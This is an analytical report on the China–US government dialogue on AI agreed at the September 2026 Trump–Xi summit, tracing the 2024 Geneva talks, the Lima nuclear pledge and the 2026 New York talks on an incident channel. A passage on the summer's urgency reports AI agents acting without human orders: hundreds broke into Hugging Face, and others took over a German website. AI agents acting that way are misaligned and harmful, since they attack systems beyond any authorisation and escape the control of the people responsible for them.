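# The China–US AI dialogue agreed at the September 2026 Trump–Xi summit

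## The governments, the officials and the summits of 2026

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold government talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up an incident channel through which either government could warn the other of a serious AI incident. The agreement resulted from President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, where he met President Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the dialogue and the incident channel together as the seventh of eight outcomes in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

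The White House announced the same talks as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, so the American title makes the talks sound narrower than they are. The two governments had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. The 2026 talks are the first under Trump, as the Washington Examiner noted in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

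### Four planned meetings

Trump and Xi planned to meet four times in 2026, twice in each country. By 6 December they had met three times.

| Meeting | Dates in 2026 | Occasion | Held by 6 December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit | 13–15 May | Trump's state visit to China | Yes |
| Washington summit | 23–25 September | Xi's state visit to the United States | Yes |
| Shenzhen meeting | November, alongside the APEC summit of 18–19 November | APEC leaders' summit, hosted by China | Yes |
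| Miami meeting | 14–15 December | G20 summit, hosted by the United States | No |

Trump's trip to China in May was the first by an American president in nine years. In September, Xi made his first state visit to Washington in 11 years. They had also met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, so the Washington summit was their third meeting in person since Trump returned to office, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

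The last two meetings on the calendar are tied to larger gatherings. One is the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include Russia. President Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and the three leaders reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). The other is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies whose leaders meet once a year. The United States holds the chair in 2026. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported from unnamed sources that Washington had cut down the G20 agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

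In September China and the United States promised to support each other as summit hosts, and China's Foreign Ministry wrote that the two leaders "intend to attend each other's meetings". On 5 December the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Trump, speaking in Florida, had announced that Xi would attend the G20 there (*Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 2026).

This calendar gave officials working on the AI dialogue a series of dates by which they needed something to show. The Korean news agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, said the November deadline for the next AI exchange appeared to be linked to the Shenzhen meeting.

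### Who runs the talks

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary (the equivalent of a finance minister), leads for the United States. He works alongside Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements for the president. Their Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng, a vice premier (a deputy to the head of government) who handles economic and trade talks with the United States. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, is also a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body. He briefed reporters after both the Beijing and the Washington summits. These briefings are the fullest public explanation of what China thinks it agreed to.

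Washington put AI into its economic and trade channel with Beijing rather than giving it to a science ministry or a security agency. The choice makes more sense given how the two governments already dealt with each other. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), published in May, Wang described two working channels under the presidents: a political and diplomatic one, which foreign policy officials run, and an economic and trade one.

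Asked about this before the September summit, a senior administration official said it made sense for Bessent to have the job because he and Greer were the "point guys on China" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The administration had other people for AI, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina that month.

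Bessent had dealt with AI issues before, though. In June he had stood with Trump at a press conference during a G7 meeting, where the administration and the heads of AI companies discussed a US-led effort to coordinate AI standards. He had also helped calm relations between the administration and Anthropic after the AI company fell out with the Pentagon. People familiar with his work told Curi and Caputo that the private sector trusted him.

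The arrangement puts AI on the same agenda as tariffs and rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics and that China can withhold. Bessent, Greer and He met in New York on 20 September to prepare the summit, and their agenda covered all three issues and a trade truce due to expire in November, as The Straits Times reported in *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China also presented the AI exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, in the Xinhua report that China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

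Using negotiators who already meet often is convenient, but it also means that either side could hold back on AI to get something on trade, or the reverse. Military matters are handled separately. In its September list, outside the eight numbered items, China said the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### How to read the documents

Most of what is publicly known about the AI dialogue comes from texts that one government or the other wrote on its own. A readout is one government's account of a meeting, which the other side has not signed. A White House fact sheet lists results for the press and the American public. China's nearest equivalent is the list of "deliverables and understandings", or consensus outcomes, that its Foreign Ministry issued after the Washington summit. The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September,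 and the English version of the Chinese list followed within hours.

The September documents contain promises between governments, but none of them is a treaty. A treaty binds both states under international law, and the US constitution requires the Senate to approve it. A government that broke one of the September promises would face political consequences at most.

Each side also chooses what to include. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), by a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit. Liu found that the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan, though in the Chinese readout Xi called it the most important issue between the two countries. The White House mentioned rare earths, but China's main diplomatic readout did not. The White House also gave a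 figure of at least $17 billion a year for Chinese purchases of American farm products, while China's commerce ministry gave no values or timelines for many of the arrangements and described key outcomes as not yet final.

The two governments' accounts also differed in September. The White House announced that China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. China's eight-item list does not mention coal, though it includes two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta and the memory of the two countries' alliance in the Second World War.

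A sensible rule is to trust an item most when both governments published it separately, as they did with the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Their announcements show that they made these promises, but not that either government has since kept them or that the two sides meant the same thing by them.

News reports need similar care. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and its summit coverage is closer to a readout than to independent reporting. Western agencies often rely on unnamed officials. In July, Reuters learned of the planned AI talks from five such people, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026).

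### "Strategic stability"

In May the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that recurs in nearly all of these documents. "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear arms control for a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first. It is much vaguer when applied to a whole relationship between two countries, and the two governments have given it different meanings.

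The American version, in the White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), was short. The administration added that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", then turned to the deals.

Wang Yi explained the phrase in four parts at his May briefing. Stability should be "positive", with cooperation as the main business of the relationship; "healthy", with competition kept within proper limits; "constant", with manageable differences and steady policy; and "lasting", so that both countries could count on peace. Wang attached conditions to the last part. Each side must respect the other's political system, "core interests" and right to development, and both must abide by the three joint communiqués, the documents that have framed relations and the handling of Taiwan since the 1970s. He said the formula would guide relations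 for the next three years and beyond.

Liu's reading of the difference is persuasive. In Washington the phrase tends to mean lowering the risk of a clash between rivals, while in Beijing it also means that the United States should stop defining the relationship by competition and should respect China's position on Taiwan.

In September the formula grew by one word. Trump and Xi agreed to base the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and both governments published it in that form. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports how Wang explained the three terms:

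- Respect covers sovereignty and territorial integrity, each country's choice of social system, and the other side's core interests.
- Fairness means settling differences through consultation and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage".
- Reciprocity means that the two countries are equals and that neither bullies the other.

Wang had asked in May for respect for core interests, so the new word moved the shared text towards China's version, but it does not make his definitions American policy.

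The AI dialogue fits both countries' readings of stability, which probably helped them agree on it. A warning line for accidents is ordinary risk reduction, which is what the Americans mean by stability. For China, a standing dialogue between the two leading AI powers is also a sign of equal rank. Wang did not mention computer chips when he explained his definition of fairness, but a Chinese negotiator could easily use its phrase about absolute advantage to argue against American limits on chip sales.

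### The AI rivalry in autumn 2026

The talks mainly concern the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. In autumn 2026, American companies had the strongest of these. "The United States remains the leader in AI," Bessent told Curi and Caputo a few days before meeting He Lifeng.

Chinese companies led in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The weights are the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps those numbers and sells access. This difference affects what a government can promise, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one after releasing its weights. Bessent expected the talks to cover both kinds.

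The United States also uses export controls to restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and related technology. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train and run frontier models. Whether the controls work as intended is disputed. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators in July that further curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Some of them argued that Washington had sought the AI talks because it feared that China was pulling ahead, and pointed to the AI partnerships with 28 countries that China had formed at a conference in Shanghai that month. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the American lead in models, but Beijing also measures the race by how many countries adopt its technology.

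Neither government wanted to slow AI development. The Trump administration had flatly rejected the AI industry's calls to pace development, citing the race with China. In the week before the New York meeting, China's Foreign Ministry pushed back against the same calls from American companies and warned against "fear-mongering".

The summits also left the dispute over technology unsettled. After the Beijing summit, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, saw little progress on AI, cyber operations or export controls, according to a summary on CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026). In May, Liu expected the new Board of Trade, a joint body for trade in "non-sensitive" goods, to exclude advanced chips and AI. By the end of September, the two governments had agreed to a separate dialogue on AI. None of China's eight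 outcomes mentions export controls, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counted technology competition among the questions the Washington summit left unresolved.

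## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Export controls had already hindered the only earlier round of AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. That round followed from a summit on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate near San Francisco, where Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The White House said the aim was to address the risks of advanced AI and "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, found the Chinese statement vaguer, and neither government explained what form the talks would take.

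Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* described AI as one of three main areas of agreement at Woodside, along with restoring contact between the two armed forces and curbing Chinese exports of fentanyl ingredients. Before the summit, experts had told the news site Breaking Defense that the two leaders might also pledge not to use AI to command nuclear weapons. Neither Biden's remarks nor the White House readout mentioned such a pledge, which came a year later.

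The first meeting took six months to arrange. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, agreed on it with Wang Yi in Beijing in April 2024. Martina and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, that American officials stressed the day before it opened that Washington's policies were not negotiable. One of those policies was China's main grievance, so Beijing had little to gain from the meeting on the issue it cared about most.

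### The Geneva round

The delegations met in private on 14 May 2024. The table draws on both governments' readouts. The American one is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). For the Chinese one, it uses two English versions, a translation by the website Geopolitechs and the Chinese government's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

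| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council (the president's security staff); Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies present | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the economic planning commission; the internet regulator; the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
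| What it argued for | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a global consensus on that basis, and use of AI for development | Beneficial, safe and fair AI, with the United Nations as the main channel for global rules |
| What it complained about | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | American restrictions on China in AI |

Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, gave no examples of Chinese misuse. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (RSIS, 2024), Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore took the Chinese complaint to refer to export controls.

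The Chinese government reported that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in AI and would carry out what their presidents had agreed near San Francisco. Watson wrote that Washington wanted to keep lines of communication open. But each government published its own account, and Geopolitechs found "very limited consensus" and no agreement or material outcome. The officials were mid-level and neither country had expected a tangible result, and Harjani thought it a good sign that they had met at all while relations were so tense.

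### The mismatch between the delegations

American accounts of the Geneva talks are harsher than the readouts. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, wrote before the 2026 Beijing summit that Washington had sent leading technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China had sent diplomats who complained about controls on AI chips. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he takes this as proof that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote more neutrally that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

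Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials found talk of losing control of AI abstract because China was focused on using AI across its economy. He also thought they tended to suspect that any American proposal to limit a technology was a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that China was really so indifferent to the most advanced AI.

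The mismatch looks smaller in the official lists than in McGuire's account. China brought its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, all of which deal with AI, and the American chairs were policy officials. The difference was clearest between the chairs, since the two Americans had technology portfolios and the Chinese chair headed a regional department. The readouts name only the chairs, so it is hard to check whether the other delegates were engineers or diplomats.

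Most of the testimony also comes from Americans, and McGuire, Sullivan and Remler all worked for the administration that organised the talks. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, another Washington think tank, faulted both sides. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the round "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", with each side arriving with its own idea of the agenda. This seems the better explanation, because even technical experts would have talked past each other if one government had come to discuss dangerous models and the other to discuss chips.

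*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the Geneva talks as focused on military applications. This is doubtful, because neither government's readout mentions military applications and neither listed its defence ministry among the participants.

### Why no second round followed

For a few months a second round looked likely. Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and China then announced that another round would take place "at an appropriate time", according to Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting* (2024) was less specific, mentioning AI safety only in a list of subjects on which the two men discussed "progress and next steps".

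No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. Sullivan's recollections suggest one reason for the slow pace. He believed that Xi and Wang accepted the need for talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take years.

The change of president then stopped the dialogue. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue it, but that the team had a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. In Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), Yao Xu and colleagues also wrote that the planned second round did not go ahead after Trump returned to the White House. Neither Sullivan nor the Fudan researchers mention a formal cancellation, and no date had been set for the second round.

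Trump's early AI policy fits this explanation. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a 2025 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described an administration that put innovation first and did not want regulation to hinder the industry. In May 2024, before the election, Harjani had warned that Trump might suspend the talks.

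China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. The two leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Remler and Jacob Stokes. The newsletter AI Safety China reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the two governments had gone two years without formally discussing AI risks.

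### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, during the APEC summit in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

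Sullivan told reporters that the Lima statement was the first of its kind by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The United States had made the commitment on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match it. In September 2024, China declined to sign a non-binding text on human control of nuclear weapons at a conference in Seoul on military AI, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). When asked in Lima what had changed since Seoul, Sullivan told reporters to ask Beijing.

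The Geneva round probably did not produce the pledge as directly as AI Safety China says, since neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons. Stokes and Remler describe "a year of grinding diplomacy" before Xi agreed, and the Geneva meeting was one part of that year.

The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president or general could keep to it while using AI to detect an incoming missile, judge whether the warning is real or draw up a list of targets, as long as a person gives the order. Later summaries often overstate its scope. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the whole system through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in such systems unrealistic. Sun would rather have the two governments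 agree on detailed red lines and bring in other nuclear powers, AI Safety China reported.

There was also no means of verification. The readout does not define human control or provide for inspections, exchanges of technical information or penalties. Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it, because an inspector who watched an officer approve a launch would still need access to secret software to learn how much a machine had influenced the decision.

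Sullivan called the statement an agreement, but MacCarthy and Schonander dispute that it was a formal one. They argue that each government had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other did. The diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. In November 2026 Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, wrote that governments in general have found it easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitments to renounce it (*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026)).

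The statement therefore probably changed little in how either country runs its nuclear forces. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in either field, and he presented the Lima statement as a place to start. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) likewise valued the statement as evidence that major powers could agree on the subject. McGuire thought the pledge was sensible but a poor model for harder bargains. He could think of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

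When Sullivan was asked whether Trump would honour the pledge, he said he had no assurances. In the spring of 2026 Chatham House suggested that Trump and Xi reaffirm it, and Stokes and Remler argued that doing so would fit Trump's call for arms control talks with China and Russia. No public reaffirmation by the Trump administration was known by early December 2026. The closest statement was Bessent's description, after the Shenzhen meeting, of a broader pledge that people should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Read literally, that pledge would include nuclear decisions.

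### How to judge a later round

The simplest test of a new dialogue is whether the officials meet a second time. An announcement of a second meeting is weak evidence that it will happen, since China made one in August 2024 and no meeting followed. A first meeting that seems unproductive is also a poor guide to whether the dialogue will succeed. Hass, who has spent seven years in unofficial AI talks with Chinese experts, said that some sessions seem to achieve nothing and that progress then comes in jumps.

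If both governments publish their delegation lists, readers can compare them by job as well as by rank, checking whether they include people who test AI models or defend computer networks, and whether a technology official or a regional diplomat leads each side. The agenda matters just as much, and Hass wants the two sides to agree on it before they meet. If they do, their readouts should describe roughly the same conversation.

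The written result at Lima was a single sentence, which each government published in its own account. A stronger text would define its terms and give each side a way to check whether the other was complying.

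## From the Beijing summit in May 2026 to the New York talks in September

Bessent was the first to mention new AI talks publicly, on 14 May, the second day of the Beijing summit. He told the American business channel CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" for AI, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, the French news agency AFP reported. Non-state actors are people or groups, such as criminal gangs, that act for no government. He also said in May that meetings could start within four to eight weeks.

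China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May in response to a reporter's question at its daily briefing. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo added that China and the US, as the two leading AI powers, needed to work together to develop AI and improve its governance.

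### Two versions of the May agreement

Bessent and Guo agreed that the governments would talk, but on little else. Bessent described a security measure to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Guo spoke of development, governance and the welfare of the international community, and mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors.

The American aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors was awkward for China, whose companies lead in open-weight models, because anyone can download such models, including criminal gangs. A serious effort would therefore restrict those companies more than American ones that keep their weights closed. Chinese officials seem to have recognized this, since analysts told Reuters in July that Beijing wanted to know whether Washington would restrict Chinese open-weight models.

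The White House's fact sheet of 17 May does not mention AI. It covers subjects including Iran's nuclear programme, 200 Boeing aircraft and export listings for more than 400 American beef plants, and it calls the new Boards of Trade and Investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement. A plan to hold talks may have seemed too minor to include in a list of deals. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing but had not formalised it at the time. The public evidence for the May agreement was therefore a cabinet member's television interviews on one side and a spokesperson's reply to a question on the other.

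Much of the interest in talks came from Mythos, a model that Anthropic had finished in the spring and withheld from the general public because it was so good at finding ways into computer systems. After the summit, several specialists discussed its effect in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that Chinese officials had first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real reason to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

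Lee's account helps explain why China agreed to talk in 2026. Chinese officials had treated runaway AI as an academic subject in Geneva, but Mythos could threaten China's existing networks. Washington wanted the talks to help keep such models away from criminals, while Beijing wanted to find out what an American company, or the American government, might do with one.

### The plans reported in July

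Bessent's timetable slipped. Even if he set it on 31 May, eight weeks would have ended in late July, and the talks took place eight weeks later. On 21 July Reuters, in an article carried by AsiaOne, reported that the two governments would meet in September, probably before Xi's visit. Four of its five sources said that Bessent would lead the US side. Preparations were at an early stage, and the governments had not yet settled the agenda, the location or the other participants.

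One of the sources said Chinese authorities would spend another month on internal discussions before choosing which ministries to send. Those discussions may account for part of the delay. The same person said China wanted the Americans to engage seriously and discuss technical issues rather than hold political talks. Americans who took part in the Geneva talks had made much the same complaint about China.

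Besides the treatment of open-weight models, the analysts put Mythos itself and how the United States would control the release of later frontier models on Beijing's list. Washington could not easily answer the question about later models, because the Trump administration was still discussing voluntary safety standards with American companies and had announced no regulatory measures. China, concerned by the hacking potential that Mythos had shown, was considering its own controls on foreign access to its most powerful models. On this one point, Chinese officials were moving towards Bessent's aim of limiting who could obtain such systems.

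Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that the two sides were unlikely to solve any major problem at a first meeting and would probably try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". Any promise about releasing, testing or guarding powerful models has to specify which models it covers. A definition could rest on the computing power used to train a model or on what the model can do in tests, and the choice would determine which companies in each country had to comply.

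Trump confirmed on 23 July that he and Xi would discuss AI in September. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concession on technology or export controls.

### What raised the urgency over the summer

In early September, Reuters reported details of the American agenda in an article that The Jerusalem Post published as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The article linked the talks' increased urgency to two incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. In July, nearly 700 agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the spring, another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a message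 board for other agents.

Both incidents involved software from an American company, and neither attack was aimed at China. They were still relevant to the talks because no person had ordered them. A government that finds a foreign company's agents in its networks has to decide, perhaps quickly, whether it is facing an accident or an attack. Triolo, who in July had expected little more than definitions, now said of the talks, "It is now or never."

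The American agenda had also grown. According to one of Reuters' two sources, Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It was also worried that a Chinese company would build a model as capable as Mythos.

The same source said that the Americans wanted to raise distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, usually larger and more expensive, model. This was a complaint about China rather than a shared risk. In June Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the talks, three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation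 and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation "groundless". Lim and Kok wrote that the growing competition had put the dialogue at risk, but neither government cancelled it.

In early September, China had still not settled on who would lead its side. He Lifeng was Bessent's usual counterpart, but Reuters' second source said Beijing might instead send Ding Xuexiang. Ding coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's seven-member top body. Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might also attend. Sending Ding would have moved the talks out of the trade channel and given China a lead official with direct responsibility for AI.

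A White House official added to the confusion by telling Reuters that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". The talks took place on September 20, about two weeks after this statement, and also covered trade, so the denial may have been literally true.

On 16 September Curi and Caputo published a statement in which Bessent said the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and a "bifurcation of our two systems". Bifurcation here probably means separate American and Chinese AI systems with different technology and rules. Chinese officials could welcome the aim of avoiding such a split, but American export controls encourage one.

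### The New York talks

Bessent and He Lifeng met on Sunday 20 September at the Manhattan headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bank lent the space because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, but it took no part in the talks. Greer joined Bessent, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang joined He. Lower-ranking officials continued the meetings on Monday.

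The officials Stanciuc named all work on economic policy or trade, and they did not include Kratsios or Yin. China may have wanted technical discussions, but any that took place were probably among the working-level teams, and neither government is known to have published a list of those teams' members.

The two governments gave very unequal accounts of the day. The American column in the table draws on Stanciuc, Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), and an interview Bessent gave CNBC on 21 September, which a Hong Kong business newspaper summarised in Chinese (信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). The Chinese column draws on the Xinhua report that China Daily carried and on the commerce ministry's briefing of 24 September, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

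| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI subjects discussed | Common goals and threats; runaway agents; non-state actors; a way to report incidents | "AI-related issues" |
| Incident channel | Proposed on 20 September; agreed, according to Bessent on 21 September | Not mentioned |
| Export controls on AI chips | Excluded from the talks | Not mentioned |
| Next step on AI | A meeting in Shenzhen in about two months | "Close communication" under the trade mechanism |

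Xinhua's four-sentence report covered AI in its last sentence. Li Chenggang told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI was among the subjects, but he did not describe the discussion. Nearly everything known about what was discussed therefore comes from the American side, mostly from Bessent.

Bessent said in the bank's lobby on Sunday night that Washington wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". He said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and compared AI to other cross-border activity in which two powers benefit from being more transparent with each other. Stanciuc wrote that Bessent presented the mechanism as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty.

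On Monday he told CNBC that he hoped the two sides would start discussing protocols, so that they could reach a common understanding of the main AI risks. He was more specific about those risks than before, naming runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. He had been raising non-state actors since May, but his reported remarks then did not mention runaway agents. Their addition suggests that the incidents reported over the summer had changed what Washington wanted to discuss.

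Bessent also said that US AI laboratories must answer for what their agents do and could slow down their research whenever they liked. The administration was thus willing to discuss runaway agents with China while leaving the pace of development to the companies.

His hope of starting to discuss protocols also shows how early the process was. Triolo had expected an attempt to define basic terms, and Bessent still described a common understanding of the risks as a goal. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, nevertheless told Lim and Kok that the meeting was a success because both sides had committed themselves to continue. He thought they could leave more sensitive matters, such as distillation and the use of AI in weapons, for later.

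Greer said that export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them were not part of the talks. Chen Xia had predicted this, and it left China's main grievance from Geneva unanswered. But the two teams did discuss one export control rule in their trade consultations. According to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026), they talked about extending the Kuala Lumpur arrangements of October 2025, which were due to expire on 10 November. Under those arrangements, Washington had suspended a rule that applied its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by one on its restricted list.

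This gave China something to gain or lose in the same meetings, although no public evidence shows that either side traded AI commitments for the extension. China's commerce ministry listed the extension among the points the teams had reached consensus on. When CNBC asked Bessent about it, he said only that they had discussed it.

### Had China accepted the incident line?

On Sunday, Bessent said the United States "has proposed" an emergency line for AI safety incidents. On Monday, according to the Hong Kong newspaper's summary, he said the two sides had agreed to establish a formal dialogue that included the line. Stanciuc reported the same day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea.

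Chinese officials may have agreed in Monday's working-level meetings, but more probably He Lifeng accepted the general idea of a line on Sunday and left its design, and any announcement, until the presidents met. American descriptions remained imprecise even after both governments had announced the channel. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something Washington was going to propose. The reports are easiest to reconcile if the two governments agreed to have a line before either had shown the other how it would work.

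### Which round was the first?

On 24 September the commerce ministry's spokesman He Yadong told reporters in Beijing that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation ...", at that mechanism's eighth round. Officials from the two countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024, so the dialogue was the first only under this mechanism.

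The Beijing newspaper 新京报 specified in its headline that this was the first AI dialogue under the China–US trade consultation mechanism (*商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026), but its summary mentioned only a first dialogue on AI. China Daily was clearer, calling New York the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and Geneva the first between the two governments.

The officials who discussed AI in New York also spent part of the day on tariffs and the Board of Trade, so the meeting did not quite match Reuters' description of talks devoted exclusively to AI. It was the second official meeting on AI overall and the first within the trade mechanism. A November round would be the third overall and the second within the mechanism.

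This explains why the two governments announced after the Washington summit both that they were establishing an AI dialogue and that its "next round" would take place in November. The phrase "next round" makes sense only if the New York talks were the previous one.

American reports show the same overlap. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, wrote that the officials had discussed setting up a formal dialogue, while Lim and Kok reported Bessent saying it had been established. Evidently the officials both held a first round of talks on AI and agreed to continue them, and the presidents could then announce the dialogue as a new institution.

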